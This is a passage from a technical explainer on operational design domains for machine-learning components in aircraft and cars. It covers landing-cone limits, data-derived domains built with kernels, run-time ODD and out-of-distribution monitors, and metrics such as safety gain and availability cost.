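| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Converting the angles to metres explains the name. If the distance and angles are all measured from the same point on the runway, an aircraft 3 nautical miles (5,556 m) out must be between about 213 and 369 m high and no more than 389 m to either side. At 0.08 nautical miles (148 m), it must be between about 6 and 10 m high and no more than 10 m to either side.

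At airports with parallel runways, the second condition can put the first part of even a perfectly flown approach outside the ODD. Suppose two runways start side by side, 300 m apart. An aircraft exactly in line with one of them is also inside the other's cone until it is about 2.3 nautical miles away, because beyond that distance 4° to the side is more than 300 m. The aircraft would therefore enter the ODD only on the way down.

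Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public dataset with 12,212 synthetic training images made in Google Earth Studio. Each image comes with the aircraft's position and attitude, which they could compare with the six ranges. They found that 7,868 images, or 64%, lay inside the cone. The other 4,344 show views that the detector is not supposed to handle. Without the check, the researchers would have trained the detector on those images too.

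They removed those images and divided the rest by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in both sets and made the detector look better than it was. Removing the images was consistent with the written domain, but it may not be the best way to train a detector, since EASA allows wider ranges where they help. Dario and colleagues did not report a comparison with a detector trained on all 12,212 images.

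The 64% also refers to the cone alone. The dataset has an estimated time of day for each image but no record of weather or lighting, so the researchers could not check the fourth condition, and the share of images that meet all four conditions may be lower. The detector also learned from only 22 runways, although the written domain includes any runway in the world with distinctive markings.

### From the flight to the picture

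The cone says where the aircraft may be, but the detector receives only pixels. An invented camera shows how to get from one to the other. Let it be 1,000 pixels wide with a 60° field of view. The width of a runway in the picture is then approximately

width in pixels = 866 × (runway width ÷ distance)

where 866 follows from the camera's width and field of view. A runway 45 m across is about 7 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles and about 263 pixels wide at 0.08. The range of distances in the cone has become a requirement on images: the detector must find runways from 7 to 263 pixels wide, and its training data should include that whole range.

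Detection is harder when the runway looks small in the image. Dario and colleagues accept a detection only if the predicted and true boxes have an intersection over union of at least 0.7, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 7 pixels wide and the prediction is the right size but 2 pixels too far left, the boxes share 5 columns out of 9, which gives 0.56 and counts as a failure. The same error would hardly matter close to the runway. An engineer might choose a sharper camera or reduce the component's maximum distance to 2 nautical miles, but reducing the distance would leave a gap in the system's domain.

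Weather is harder than distance to translate into limits on the image. Fog lowers contrast, so "no fog" might be specified as a minimum contrast. But a grey runway on grey ground has low contrast even on a clear day, so this limit would exclude some clear views. It could also admit thin fog over a bright runway.

Once the image requirements exist, engineers have to compare the dataset with them. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a process that starts with a plain-language ODD, breaks it into dimensions such as road type and weather, turns those into a formal set of scenarios, and links every data point to the scenarios it illustrates. Engineers can then check whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the whole dataset represents the domain without bias. For the runway detector, they might find no images, or only three,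 with a strong roll at long range. They would add images for that scenario and could discard surplus ones from others. The paper is a plan for a doctoral thesis, and tests on driving datasets are still to come.

### Boxes, polytopes and convex hulls

The landing cone is easy to check because its six ranges form a box in six dimensions. A program makes twelve comparisons, two per parameter, and the aircraft is inside if all of them hold. The box shape depends on the choice of coordinates, since the same region has sloping sides when expressed in metres.

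A polytope is a more general region with flat faces. Engineers write a convex one as

A·x ≤ b

where x is the list of attribute values and each row of the matrix A, with its entry in b, gives one linear limit. They can join several convex pieces to form a region that has dents or gaps. The motorway car's rain rule, for instance, produces two boxes, one for rain up to 4 mm/h and speeds up to 130 km/h, and one for heavier rain and speeds up to 80 km/h. Flat faces fit a curved limit only approximately. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a limit based on it would need many small faces.

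In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider polytopes suitable when experts already know the limits. They are interested in systems whose limits nobody knows but that have many records of past operation. The simplest way to get a region from records is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.

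A convex hull also contains every point between the recorded ones, which can be dangerous. Suppose the motorway car has safely driven at 130 km/h in rain of 2 mm/h and at 80 km/h in rain of 8 mm/h. The midpoint of these two records, 105 km/h in rain of 5 mm/h, lies in the hull even though the rain rule forbids it.

### The kernel method

Christensen and colleagues instead build the domain out of many small regions, one around each record. They call a record that serves this purpose an anchor. Around anchor xᵢ, the local affinity of a new situation x is

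αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ sets the length scale for each attribute, which is how far the anchor's influence extends along it. If r is the distance from the anchor measured in length scales, the formula is exp(−r²/2), which equals 1 at the anchor and falls smoothly towards 0 as r grows.

The width of each anchor's kernel (the bell-shaped function above) depends on the spacing of the data. An anchor with close neighbours gets a wide kernel, up to √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbours, where N is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors that is about 2.6 gaps, enough to cover the spaces between them. An isolated anchor gets a narrow kernel, so one stray record adds only a small, separate region to the domain.

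The next step combines all the local values into one:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A situation is inside the domain if α(x) is at least some threshold ζ. Take a situation that lies one length scale from one anchor and two from another, with no others nearby. The local affinities are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−2) = 0.135, so

α = 1 − (1 − 0.607) × (1 − 0.135) = 1 − 0.393 × 0.865 = 0.66

With a threshold of 0.5, the situation is inside the domain. Both the 0.66 and the threshold measure only closeness to recorded situations, not the probability of safe operation.

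The threshold should not be a guess. Christensen and colleagues hold back some records that count as inside and don't use them as anchors. They compute α for each and sort the values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th lowest, with

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋

where n is the number of held-back records, ε is the share of valid situations that the engineers are willing to exclude by mistake, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 99 records and ε = 0.1, k is 10, so the tenth-lowest value becomes the threshold. A new valid record then falls below it with a probability of at most 10%, provided that it comes from the same source as the held-back ones. The calibration puts no limit on the opposite error, which is to accept a situation that should be outside.

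For that error, the engineers can supply points they know to be outside. The combined affinity at each of these must not exceed a small bound ξ, such as 0.01. If it does, the algorithm takes the point with the highest affinity, shrinks the kernel of the anchor that contributes most to the affinity there, and checks again.

Suppose the situation above is known to lie outside the domain, and each shrinking step halves the entries of Σᵢ. Halving them doubles the number in the exponent, so the nearer anchor's affinity drops from 0.607 to 0.368 and the combined affinity drops to 0.45. After six steps, four on the nearer anchor and two on the farther, the point is four length scales from each anchor, its combined affinity is 0.0007, and the process stops. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always stops after finitely many steps. But each kernel shrinks in every direction, so valid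 situations on the side of an anchor away from the outside point lose affinity too.

### Synthetic and aviation tests

Christensen and colleagues placed 1,000 anchors on invented regions whose true shape they knew, then used intersection over union to measure how well the reconstructed region matched the true one. The threshold was 0.5.

| True region | Kernel method | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
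| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Curved band ("banana") | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring with a hole | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull does slightly better on the ring only because the hole is small, a sixteenth of the full disc, so filling it in barely lowers this score. If the hole were the one unsafe combination of speed and rain, the hull would be by far the worse choice. In these two-dimensional tests, standard statistical methods for estimating where data lies ranked points about as well as the kernel method, and often slightly better. Christensen and colleagues want a region that is consistent with the known outside points and is the same whenever anyone repeats the calculation, whatever the order of the records; they don't claim a better estimate.

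Calibration kept the share of valid points wrongly excluded between 9.9% and 10.4%, against a target of 10%. In 72 tests, the shrinking rule put every known outside point below its bound and excluded at most 5% of the valid test points that had been inside.

The aviation tests used two collision-avoidance systems, a vertical one that advises a pilot to climb or descend and a horizontal one that advises a turn. With 622,110 recorded states as anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, over 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But at the threshold for a 10% error budget, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The budget applies to situations like those on record, and the records include no states from large parts of the domain.

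The known domain in both cases was a box of parameter ranges. An engineer who had those ranges would not need the kernel method, so these figures are weak evidence of how it performs on the irregular domains it is intended for. A better test cut a hole in the vertical system's domain by removing the region where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in the hole. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was also given points from the hole that were known to be outside the domain. The test shows convincingly that the kernel method can handle a domain with a hole, but this particular hole is unrealistic, because a real collision-avoidance system could hardly exclude the moments just before a collision.

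### Many dimensions

All of these methods get harder to use as the number of attributes grows. Stefani and colleagues divided the state of a similar vertical system into 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for the vertical speed of each of the two aircraft, 60 for the time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advice. These five attributes give 55,296,000 combinations.

They first reduced this number to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice. Then they removed encounters that could not lead to a near collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most 320 feet in 6 seconds, so with 6 seconds left it can come within 100 feet of a level-flying aircraft only if they are now within 420 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart. The 1.97 million rows of existing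 simulation data covered 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but engineers can turn each uncovered combination into a new test.

Some of these reductions are questionable, however. The altitude limit has a physical basis, but the first stage removed 99.7% of the combinations by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft never climbs or descends. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is also risky, because a faulty system might create a danger by telling one of them to reverse course, and tests confined to the remaining bins would miss that fault. Stefani and colleagues point out that even a covered bin shows only that one test took place there, and the system may still have given the wrong advice in that test.

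The kernel method also has trouble with higher dimensions, because the small contributions of many distant anchors add up. Twenty anchors, each two length scales away, give a combined affinity of 0.95. In a five-dimensional test with 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points that were outside the domain. Calibrating the threshold on held-out data largely fixed this. The calibrated aviation thresholds were 0.992 and 0.986, so the point with an affinity of 0.66 would have been well outside the domain under either one.

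### Unrecorded attributes and biased data

A region built from data is defined only by the attributes that were recorded. LARD has no weather column, for example, so two aircraft with the same position and attitude in the landing cone have the same affinity even if one is in sunshine and the other in fog. The kernel method therefore combines the previous section's two ways of treating unlisted conditions. It is restrictive about recorded attributes, because it excludes unusual values, but entirely permissive about missing ones.

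How engineers encode an attribute also matters. The horizontal collision-avoidance test measured bearing from −180° to 180°, and the kernels treated it as an ordinary number. Bearings of −179° and 179° are only 2° apart, but the calculation treated them as 358° apart, so a record on one side of the ±180° boundary gives almost no support to a nearly identical situation on the other.

Repeated records can also distort the region. An aircraft in level flight may log nearly the same state thousands of times, which reduces the median gap between neighbours and changes the width of every kernel. In one test, duplicates reduced the match with the duplicate-free region to 0.685. Merging records whose differences were too small for the sensors to resolve raised it to 0.936.

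No such repair exists for situations missing from the data. Christensen and colleagues recovered about 63% of the known domain at the lowest threshold using only 5,000 of the vertical system's 622,110 anchors, as much as they recovered using all of them. The other 617,000 records mostly repeated situations that the 5,000 already covered. Years of driving data from one sunny region would likewise add little coverage, and a calibration based on that data would lose its guarantee once the car met weather not found in that region.

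### Seen in the data, but not safe

Christensen and colleagues state that their region reflects where data is dense, not which conditions are safe. It excludes valid conditions that nobody recorded and includes unsafe conditions that people recorded often. They present it as one piece of evidence to use with expert judgement.

The motorway car illustrates the second error. Just after a downpour, its formula permits 130 km/h although the road is still too wet for that speed. Human drivers often make the same mistake, mostly without crashing, so logs of their driving would contain thousands of such moments, and the kernel method would place them deep inside the domain. To exclude them, someone has to mark them as outside points, which requires knowing the stopping-distance formula and having a record of the state of the road.

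## Detecting at run time that the system has left its domain

A written operational design domain (ODD) protects people only if a monitor checks that the car is still inside it during driving. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that people cannot define the boundaries of an ODD with certainty, so a vehicle has to keep checking whether it is within them.

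A neural network that finds lane lines for a car can fail while every written condition holds, so checking those conditions is not enough. The car may also need monitors for the network's input and output.

### From a measurement to a response

An ODD monitor measures each attribute, allows for measurement error, evaluates the conditions, filters out rapid switching in the result, and then triggers a response.

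Sensors measure some attributes directly, but many have to be calculated. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring chain built for a drone that stands in for an air taxi. A detector uses the drone's camera to find people on the landing pad, and its domain covers heights of 20 to 50 m above the ground, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of vertical. Satellite positioning gives the height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracts the height of the terrain, which it takes from a map. An error in the map therefore causes an error in the calculated height, even if the satellite receiver works perfectly.

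The motorway car has a similar problem with road type, which it looks up on a map from its position. If that position is off by 15 m, the car could identify the road as a service road beside the motorway. The age of a measurement matters too. If a weather service sent the rain rate ten minutes ago, a car doing 130 km/h has since travelled more than 20 km.

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) treats each measured variable as a true value plus random noise:

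G = F + V

Here G is the reading, F the true value and V the noise. The monitor has only G, but the limit in the ODD applies to F. Suppose the noise in a visibility sensor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 m. If the reading is 215 m and the car has no other information, the probability that the true visibility is below 200 m is about 7%.

Coarse sensors cause a different kind of error. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* sorts fog into bands of visibility, including one from 60 to 244 m. If the motorway car's sensor reported only the band, the car could not tell 210 m from 100 m and would have to treat any visibility below 244 m as outside its ODD.

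A missing measurement can leave it unknown whether the system is inside its domain, as in the solver's check of the fog situation. The safe rule at run time is to treat "unknown" as outside the domain.

The response depends on which condition has failed. In steady rain, the motorway car can slow to 80 km/h and carry on. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which ODD monitoring triggers such reduced operation before performance becomes unsafe. A report for CEDR, the organisation of European road directors, distinguishes the violation of an attribute from a condition for leaving the ODD, and also considers how long a violation lasts. Under the strict definition, any violated condition is an exit, but the car should not need an emergency stop for a brief violation that it can correct itself.

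On the drone, a "safety switch" accepts the detector's results only when the monitors detect no violation. Torens and colleagues also describe a warning light and a count of the images rejected in the last 30 seconds, while the pilot still sees the video. They had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot, so a person still had to act on the warnings.

### Safety margins and hysteresis

The motorway car must have at least 200 m of visibility. Suppose its sensor can be wrong by up to 20 m in either direction and takes 2 seconds to produce a result, and that visibility falls by up to 5 m per second as the car drives into fog. The monitor's threshold then has to allow for all three:

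exit threshold = limit + sensor error + (rate of change × delay)

= 200 + 20 + (5 × 2) = 230 m

When the sensor reads 230 m, the true visibility may have been only 210 m, and it may have fallen to 200 m by the time the result arrives. The margin can also make the car end automated driving while it is still well inside its ODD, for example when the true visibility is 245 m but the sensor reads 225 m.

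A monitor that relies only on a threshold can also keep switching between "inside the domain" and "outside the domain". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives as examples a 250 ms limit on network latency and a 90% limit on humidity. A vehicle operating near either limit could cross it repeatedly without detecting the changes. A car that detected every crossing might repeatedly ask its driver to take over and then offer to drive again.

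Hysteresis prevents this by using one threshold for leaving and a stricter one for returning. The gap between them should be at least as large as the variation in the readings. In steady visibility, this sensor's readings can differ by up to 40 m, so the car should return only at 270 m. At that reading, the true visibility is at least 250 m, so later readings cannot fall below 230 m unless conditions change.

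| Time | Reading | One threshold (230 m) | Hysteresis (230 m and 270 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 245 m | Inside | Inside |
| 10 s | 228 m | Outside | Outside |
| 20 s | 236 m | Inside | Outside |
| 30 s | 226 m | Outside | Outside |
| 40 s | 241 m | Inside | Outside |
| 50 s | 275 m | Inside | Inside |

The single threshold produces four changes in this minute, and hysteresis produces two. The ODD still has one limit, at 200 m, and only the monitor uses the two thresholds.

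Spray from a lorry can cause a different kind of false alarm by making one or two readings drop sharply. The monitor can use the median of the last five readings, so that two bad readings don't trigger an alarm. In real fog, the median drops at the third low reading, which comes 0.2 seconds after the first if the sensor takes ten readings a second. The maker has to add those 0.2 seconds to the delay in the formula, which raises the exit threshold by another metre.

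A monitor can wait much longer before allowing a return than before reporting an exit, because the extra wait only reduces the system's availability. Torens and colleagues ask whether a learned component should be allowed to return at all after its first error. A permanent ban would be simple and cautious, but ten seconds of fog would then end automated driving for the rest of the trip.

### Rules and temporal logic

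Most ODD monitors apply fixed rules like these. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify such monitors and have them certified, which is much harder to do with a monitor trained on data.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, and temporal logic provides a way to write them. Two of its operators are enough for the motorway car. H with a time span means "throughout that time", and O means "at least once during that time". The condition that Shakeri's grammar could not express, visibility below 200 m for five seconds, becomes:

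H[last 5 s] (s < 200)

The other operator helps with the wet road after a downpour, when the original formula permits 130 km/h as soon as the rain stops. The maker could add this rule:

O[last 20 min] (p > 4) → v ≤ 80

If the rain rate has exceeded 4 mm/h at any time in the last 20 minutes, the car must not exceed 80 km/h. To apply this rule, the monitor needs to store only the last time the rate was above 4 mm/h. But the rule works only for rain that the car measured. If a shower ended five minutes before the car arrived, the road is still wet, but the monitor has no record of the rain and does not apply the limit.

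*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a system that combines run-time monitoring with a neural network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Torens and colleagues describe a related system that uses a temporal-logic monitor called R2U2. That system switches to a different neural network or to a conventional controller when it detects degraded performance. Their own drone follows a simpler timing rule, in which a timer raises a flag if the drone takes too long to reach its next waypoint.

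### Three overlapping regions

The conditions in the ODD, the data a model learned from and the inputs it gets right are three different things. Dario and colleagues explain this with a diagram in which each point is a possible camera image. A large circle contains the images that satisfy the ODD, and a smaller circle inside it contains those that resemble the training data. An irregular patch marks the images the model gets right. It covers most of the smaller circle, with some gaps, and in places extends into the rest of the ODD.

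| Image given to the runway detector | In the ODD? | Like the training data? | Correct output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach on a clear day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary-looking approach with a misleading shadow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear approach over unusual red soil | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear approach with snow beside the runway | Yes | No | No |
| Approach in thin fog | No | No | Yes |

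The outputs in these examples are invented, but each combination is possible. Dario and colleagues put the small circle inside the large one partly to keep the diagram simple and partly because engineers are supposed to collect training data that matches the ODD. Real datasets don't always match the ODD, as the images from outside the landing cone showed.

An ODD monitor checks whether the system is within its operational design domain (ODD). Dario and colleagues built one for the runway detector, but it checks only whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone, so it cannot detect fog or the misleading shadow. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data, and an out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong.

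Under EASA's guidance, as Torens and colleagues quote it, a system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the specified range and distribution, whether its outputs are within their performance limits, and whether the component's confidence is high enough.

### Out-of-distribution monitors

In operation, a detector normally gets no feedback on whether its last answer was correct. Engineers therefore often monitor changes in the data as a substitute for measuring performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers.

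Torens and colleagues reduce each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour divided by 255.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread, and they use it as a substitute for contrast.
- The edge value is the share of pixels at which a filter finds a sharp change from the neighbouring pixels.

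The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. Dividing by 8, the maximum for 256 grey values, puts it between 0 and 1. A uniformly grey image scores 0, and one that uses all 256 values equally scores 1. An image that is half black and half white scores only 0.125 although its contrast could not be higher, so low entropy is an imperfect sign of low contrast.

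Dario and colleagues use the same four numbers for the runway detector. They fit a curve to the training values of each number and set limits that cut off the extremes, for example the most extreme 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers is outside the limits. If the limits cut off 1% at each end, the monitor will reject between 2% and 8% of images just like the training data, depending on how often the same image has more than one extreme number.

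Checking each number separately can miss an unusual combination. Suppose that brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.9. A new image is 1.5 standard deviations brighter than average but has 1.5 standard deviations fewer edges, as thin fog in sunlight might produce. Neither number is remarkable alone. The Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues use for several numbers at once, takes the correlation into account:

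d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new image's list of numbers, μ is the training average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. The foggy image has a distance of 6.7. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both numbers has a distance of 1.5. A cutoff of 4 would reject the foggy image and accept the other.

These statistics can detect blur, darkness or a faulty camera, but they contain almost no information about what is in the picture. Randomly rearranging the pixels of a runway image would not change its brightness, saturation or entropy. To detect unfamiliar content, a monitor has to interpret the image. One method is to train a second network to compress images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild familiar images well, so a large error suggests the image is unfamiliar.

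Even a perfect OOD monitor would not be a perfect error detector, because some changes in data are harmless and some failures occur without any detectable change (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*). For the runway detector, red soil may trigger a needless alert, and the misleading shadow may go unnoticed. Leest and colleagues also warn that badly chosen thresholds produce so many alerts that people stop paying attention.

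### Out-of-model-scope monitors

An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the model's internal values or its outputs. Dario and colleagues use a method called box abstraction. They run the detector on the training images and, for each correct detection, record the values in the last layer before the output. They then group these records and draw the smallest possible box around each group. In operation, the monitor accepts a detection if its values fall inside one of the boxes.

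Suppose a layer has only two values, though real layers have many. In one group of correct detections, the first value ranges from 2 to 3 and the second from 5 to 6. In another, the first ranges from 7 to 8 and the second from 1 to 2. Each group's ranges form a box. A new detection with values (2.4, 5.8) falls inside the first box. One with values (5, 3.5) falls between the boxes, so the monitor rejects it. A single box around all the records would have contained it, which is why the method groups them first. A wrong detection can still fall inside a box by chance.

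Confidence checks are simpler. Many networks calculate a score for each possible answer and convert the scores into confidences. With scores a for "runway" and b for "no runway", the confidence in "runway" is

eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a network gives two possible answers scores of 4 and 1, softmax converts them to a probability of 95% for the first answer, and the monitor could reject any answer below, say, 70%. But scores of −6 and −9 also give 95%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. An energy score, −ln(eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are the two scores, distinguishes these cases. It is −4.05 for the first pair and 5.95 for the second, and the higher value indicates little support for either answer. Neither method is reliable when a network gives a wrong answer a very high score, which neural networks often do.

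Other methods estimate uncertainty without relying on the model's confidence score. Engineers can train several detectors and reject an image if the detectors disagree, or run one detector repeatedly with random parts switched off. Both methods take extra computing time, and detectors trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

Consistency checks use knowledge about the task to test the system's outputs. With the invented camera from the previous section, a runway 45 m wide is 26 pixels across at a distance of 1,500 m. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s is 70 m closer one second later, so the runway should then be about 27 pixels across. If the detector reports 50 pixels, at least one of its two measurements is wrong. The check would not help if the detector had mistaken a taxiway for the runway from the start, because the taxiway also grows smoothly in the image.

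A monitor that examines detections cannot catch a missed runway, because there is no detection to examine, so this failure needs its own rule. By definition, the runway is fully visible inside the ODD, so an image without a detection there is a sign of failure. The rule depends on the ODD monitor being right about the aircraft's position.

### Learned ODD monitors

A learned ODD monitor uses on-board signals to predict whether the whole system will stay safe. To build one for the motorway car, engineers could simulate thousands of drives and label each by whether the car stayed safely in its lane. They would then train the monitor to predict the label, look for drives it gets wrong, and retrain it with those included. The simulator has an exact value for the road's grip, but the monitor may use only what the real car can measure.

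A learned monitor estimates what the system can handle, not what its maker designed it for, so it might allow night driving that the maker had excluded for lack of testing. The safest arrangement is to run the monitor alongside the written rules and let it flag exits from the domain that the rules miss, without letting it cancel any that the rules detect.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability of a safety violation within a certain number of steps. The monitor uses a learned model of how the system moves between states that the monitor cannot observe directly. Because the learned probabilities are uncertain, the model stores them as ranges, and the monitor reports the highest risk those ranges allow.

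Suppose the lane detector is either healthy or degraded, and the probability that it is degraded lies between 1% and 5%. A healthy detector loses the lane lines in 2% of images and a degraded one in 50%. The risk of leaving the lane in the next ten seconds is 0.1% with a healthy detector and 20% with a degraded one. When the detector loses the lines in an image, the probability that it is degraded rises to 20% if it began at 1%, or 57% if it began at 5%. The risk of leaving the lane is then about 4% or 11%. A cautious monitor uses the higher figure, so it raises the alarm if the threshold is 10%.

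Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor never reports less than the best possible estimate, as long as the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. A maker still has to show that this condition holds on real roads. For example, the ranges may be wrong in autumn if the simulator doesn't include wet leaves.

Henzinger et al. (2025), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, predict by extrapolating from the system's recent states, which requires no training. They derive a limit on the prediction error that assumes the system behaves smoothly, so the limit doesn't cover sudden events such as a burst tyre.

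Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, train monitors to recognise when a change after deployment has made a component's performance a safety risk. Such a monitor is also learned from its own training data, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as could a second learned monitor used to check it.

Mistakes in learned ODD limits are much easier to find in readable rules than in the weights of a neural network. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) trains a monitor based on fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true, and obtains a readable ODD specification for an object detector. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification* also learns readable limits, by fitting decision trees to simulated runs of a parking system. Its published example contains a contradiction. With dim vehicle lighting, moderate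 visibility, a high enough sun and little rain, one rule puts a car at 60 km/h outside the ODD because it is going faster than 43.79 km/h, while another puts the same car inside because it is going faster than 56.64 km/h and the rain is light. A reviewer or a solver can find this contradiction by checking the rules against each other.

### Restricting the domain after a fault

A fault can shrink the range of conditions a car can handle. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the car leave the written ODD unchanged and keep a working copy, tightening the copy's limits to match the car's remaining abilities.

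Suppose the motorway car loses its long-range sensor, and the remaining ones detect obstacles only up to 120 m away. On a damp road that allows a deceleration of 4 m/s², with a delay of one second, its speed must satisfy

v + v²/8 ≤ 120

The highest speed that does so is 27.2 m/s, or 98 km/h, so the maker might set the new limit at 95 km/h. The existing limit of 80 km/h in heavier rain can stay, because the car then needs only 105 m to stop. A car doing 130 km/h when the sensor fails is outside the restricted domain. At a gentle deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs almost ten seconds to slow to 95 km/h, and during that time it could not stop for an obstacle that it detects at 120 m.

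In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues describe the same approach for a car with weakened brakes, which can drive more slowly or leave a longer gap to other traffic. They argue that driving on within stricter limits can be safer than stopping in an unknown or dangerous place, such as an emergency lane. If the car cannot find suitable limits, it may still have to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

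The argument is convincing for a simple fault with a known effect, but weaker when the effect is uncertain or several things fail together. Fraunhofer's *safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* warns that adapting a vehicle's behaviour may be impossible or may not reduce the risk enough. Its example is the German rule that the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres, should be half the speed in km/h. Human drivers leave more room in rain, whereas an automated vehicle keeps the gap its safety model sets. Ten possible faults also give 1,024 combinations, and no maker will test a separate domain for each. A more realistic plan is to prepare restricted domains for a few likely faults and stop the car for the rest.

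### Where to place a monitor

Dario and colleagues place their monitors in series. An image must pass the ODD monitor and then the OOD monitor before it reaches the runway detector, and the out-of-model-scope monitor checks the result. This order saves computing time because the first two checks do not need the detector to run, but the system also discards some images that the detector would have got right.

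A monitor placed after the model can look for actual errors, but it has to wait for the output and depends on the model's internal values, which a badly degraded image may disturb unpredictably. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend removing such images first.

Neither approach protects against every camera fault. If the camera freezes and keeps sending the same good image, the brightness stays normal and the detector's confidence stays high. An independent position sensor can expose this fault because it shows the aircraft getting closer while the runway in the image stays the same size. But a position sensor alone would not detect dirt on the lens. The strongest check compares the two sources, using the measured position to predict roughly where the runway should appear in the image and how large it should look.

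Torens and colleagues note that certification guidelines call for the detector and its monitors to run on separate hardware, although their test did not include this. If both run on one computer, a crash disables the alarm along with the detector. The part of the system that triggers the response should therefore run on a different computer, require a regular "inside" signal, and treat a missing signal as an exit.

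## Measuring missed exits and false alarms

A monitor can miss an exit from the domain or a wrong detection, or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. A stricter monitor misses less but raises more false alarms. A monitor that rejects every input misses nothing but is useless, so a test has to count both kinds of mistake.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three metrics for this. In the simplest version, each output of the model is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it. For n outputs,

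safety gain = wrong outputs rejected ÷ n

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted ÷ n

availability cost = correct outputs rejected ÷ n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate the model would have without a monitor. A safety gain of 0.05 is therefore the maximum possible for a model that is wrong 5% of the time, but only a tenth of the maximum for one that is wrong half the time.

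The general version replaces "right" and "wrong" with scores for what happens afterwards. S is a score for safety and M a score for how much of its job the system gets done. With a model f, a monitor m and an ideal model f* that never makes a mistake, the metrics are

safety gain = average of S(f with m) − S(f)

residual hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f with m)

availability cost = average of M(f) − M(f with m)

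The averages cover the whole ODD and give more weight to more likely situations. Nobody can compute them, so testers average over a labelled set of examples and have to assume that the set represents the domain.

A monitor can score well on individual images but poorly when judged by accidents and lost driving time. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that meets a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, and ran the scene 53 times with various kinds of image damage, such as smoke or sun flare. Their monitor checked the contrast of the image and looked for detections that appeared too suddenly. Any alarm stopped the car. The monitor did well when scored image by image, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then scored it by accidents. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented only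 half of these, and the availability cost rose to 0.8. One false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so a small error rate per image led to the loss of most of the driving time.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers often test a monitor by how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which is easier to set up than a test on the model's own errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target. In one of its examples, an image classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and on 80.4% of the same images after brightening. Suppose a monitor sees 1,000 of each, accepts every ordinary image and rejects every brightened one. The classifier makes 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the brightened ones, so the monitor catches 196 of 259 errors, or 76%, but it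 also rejects 804 correct answers.

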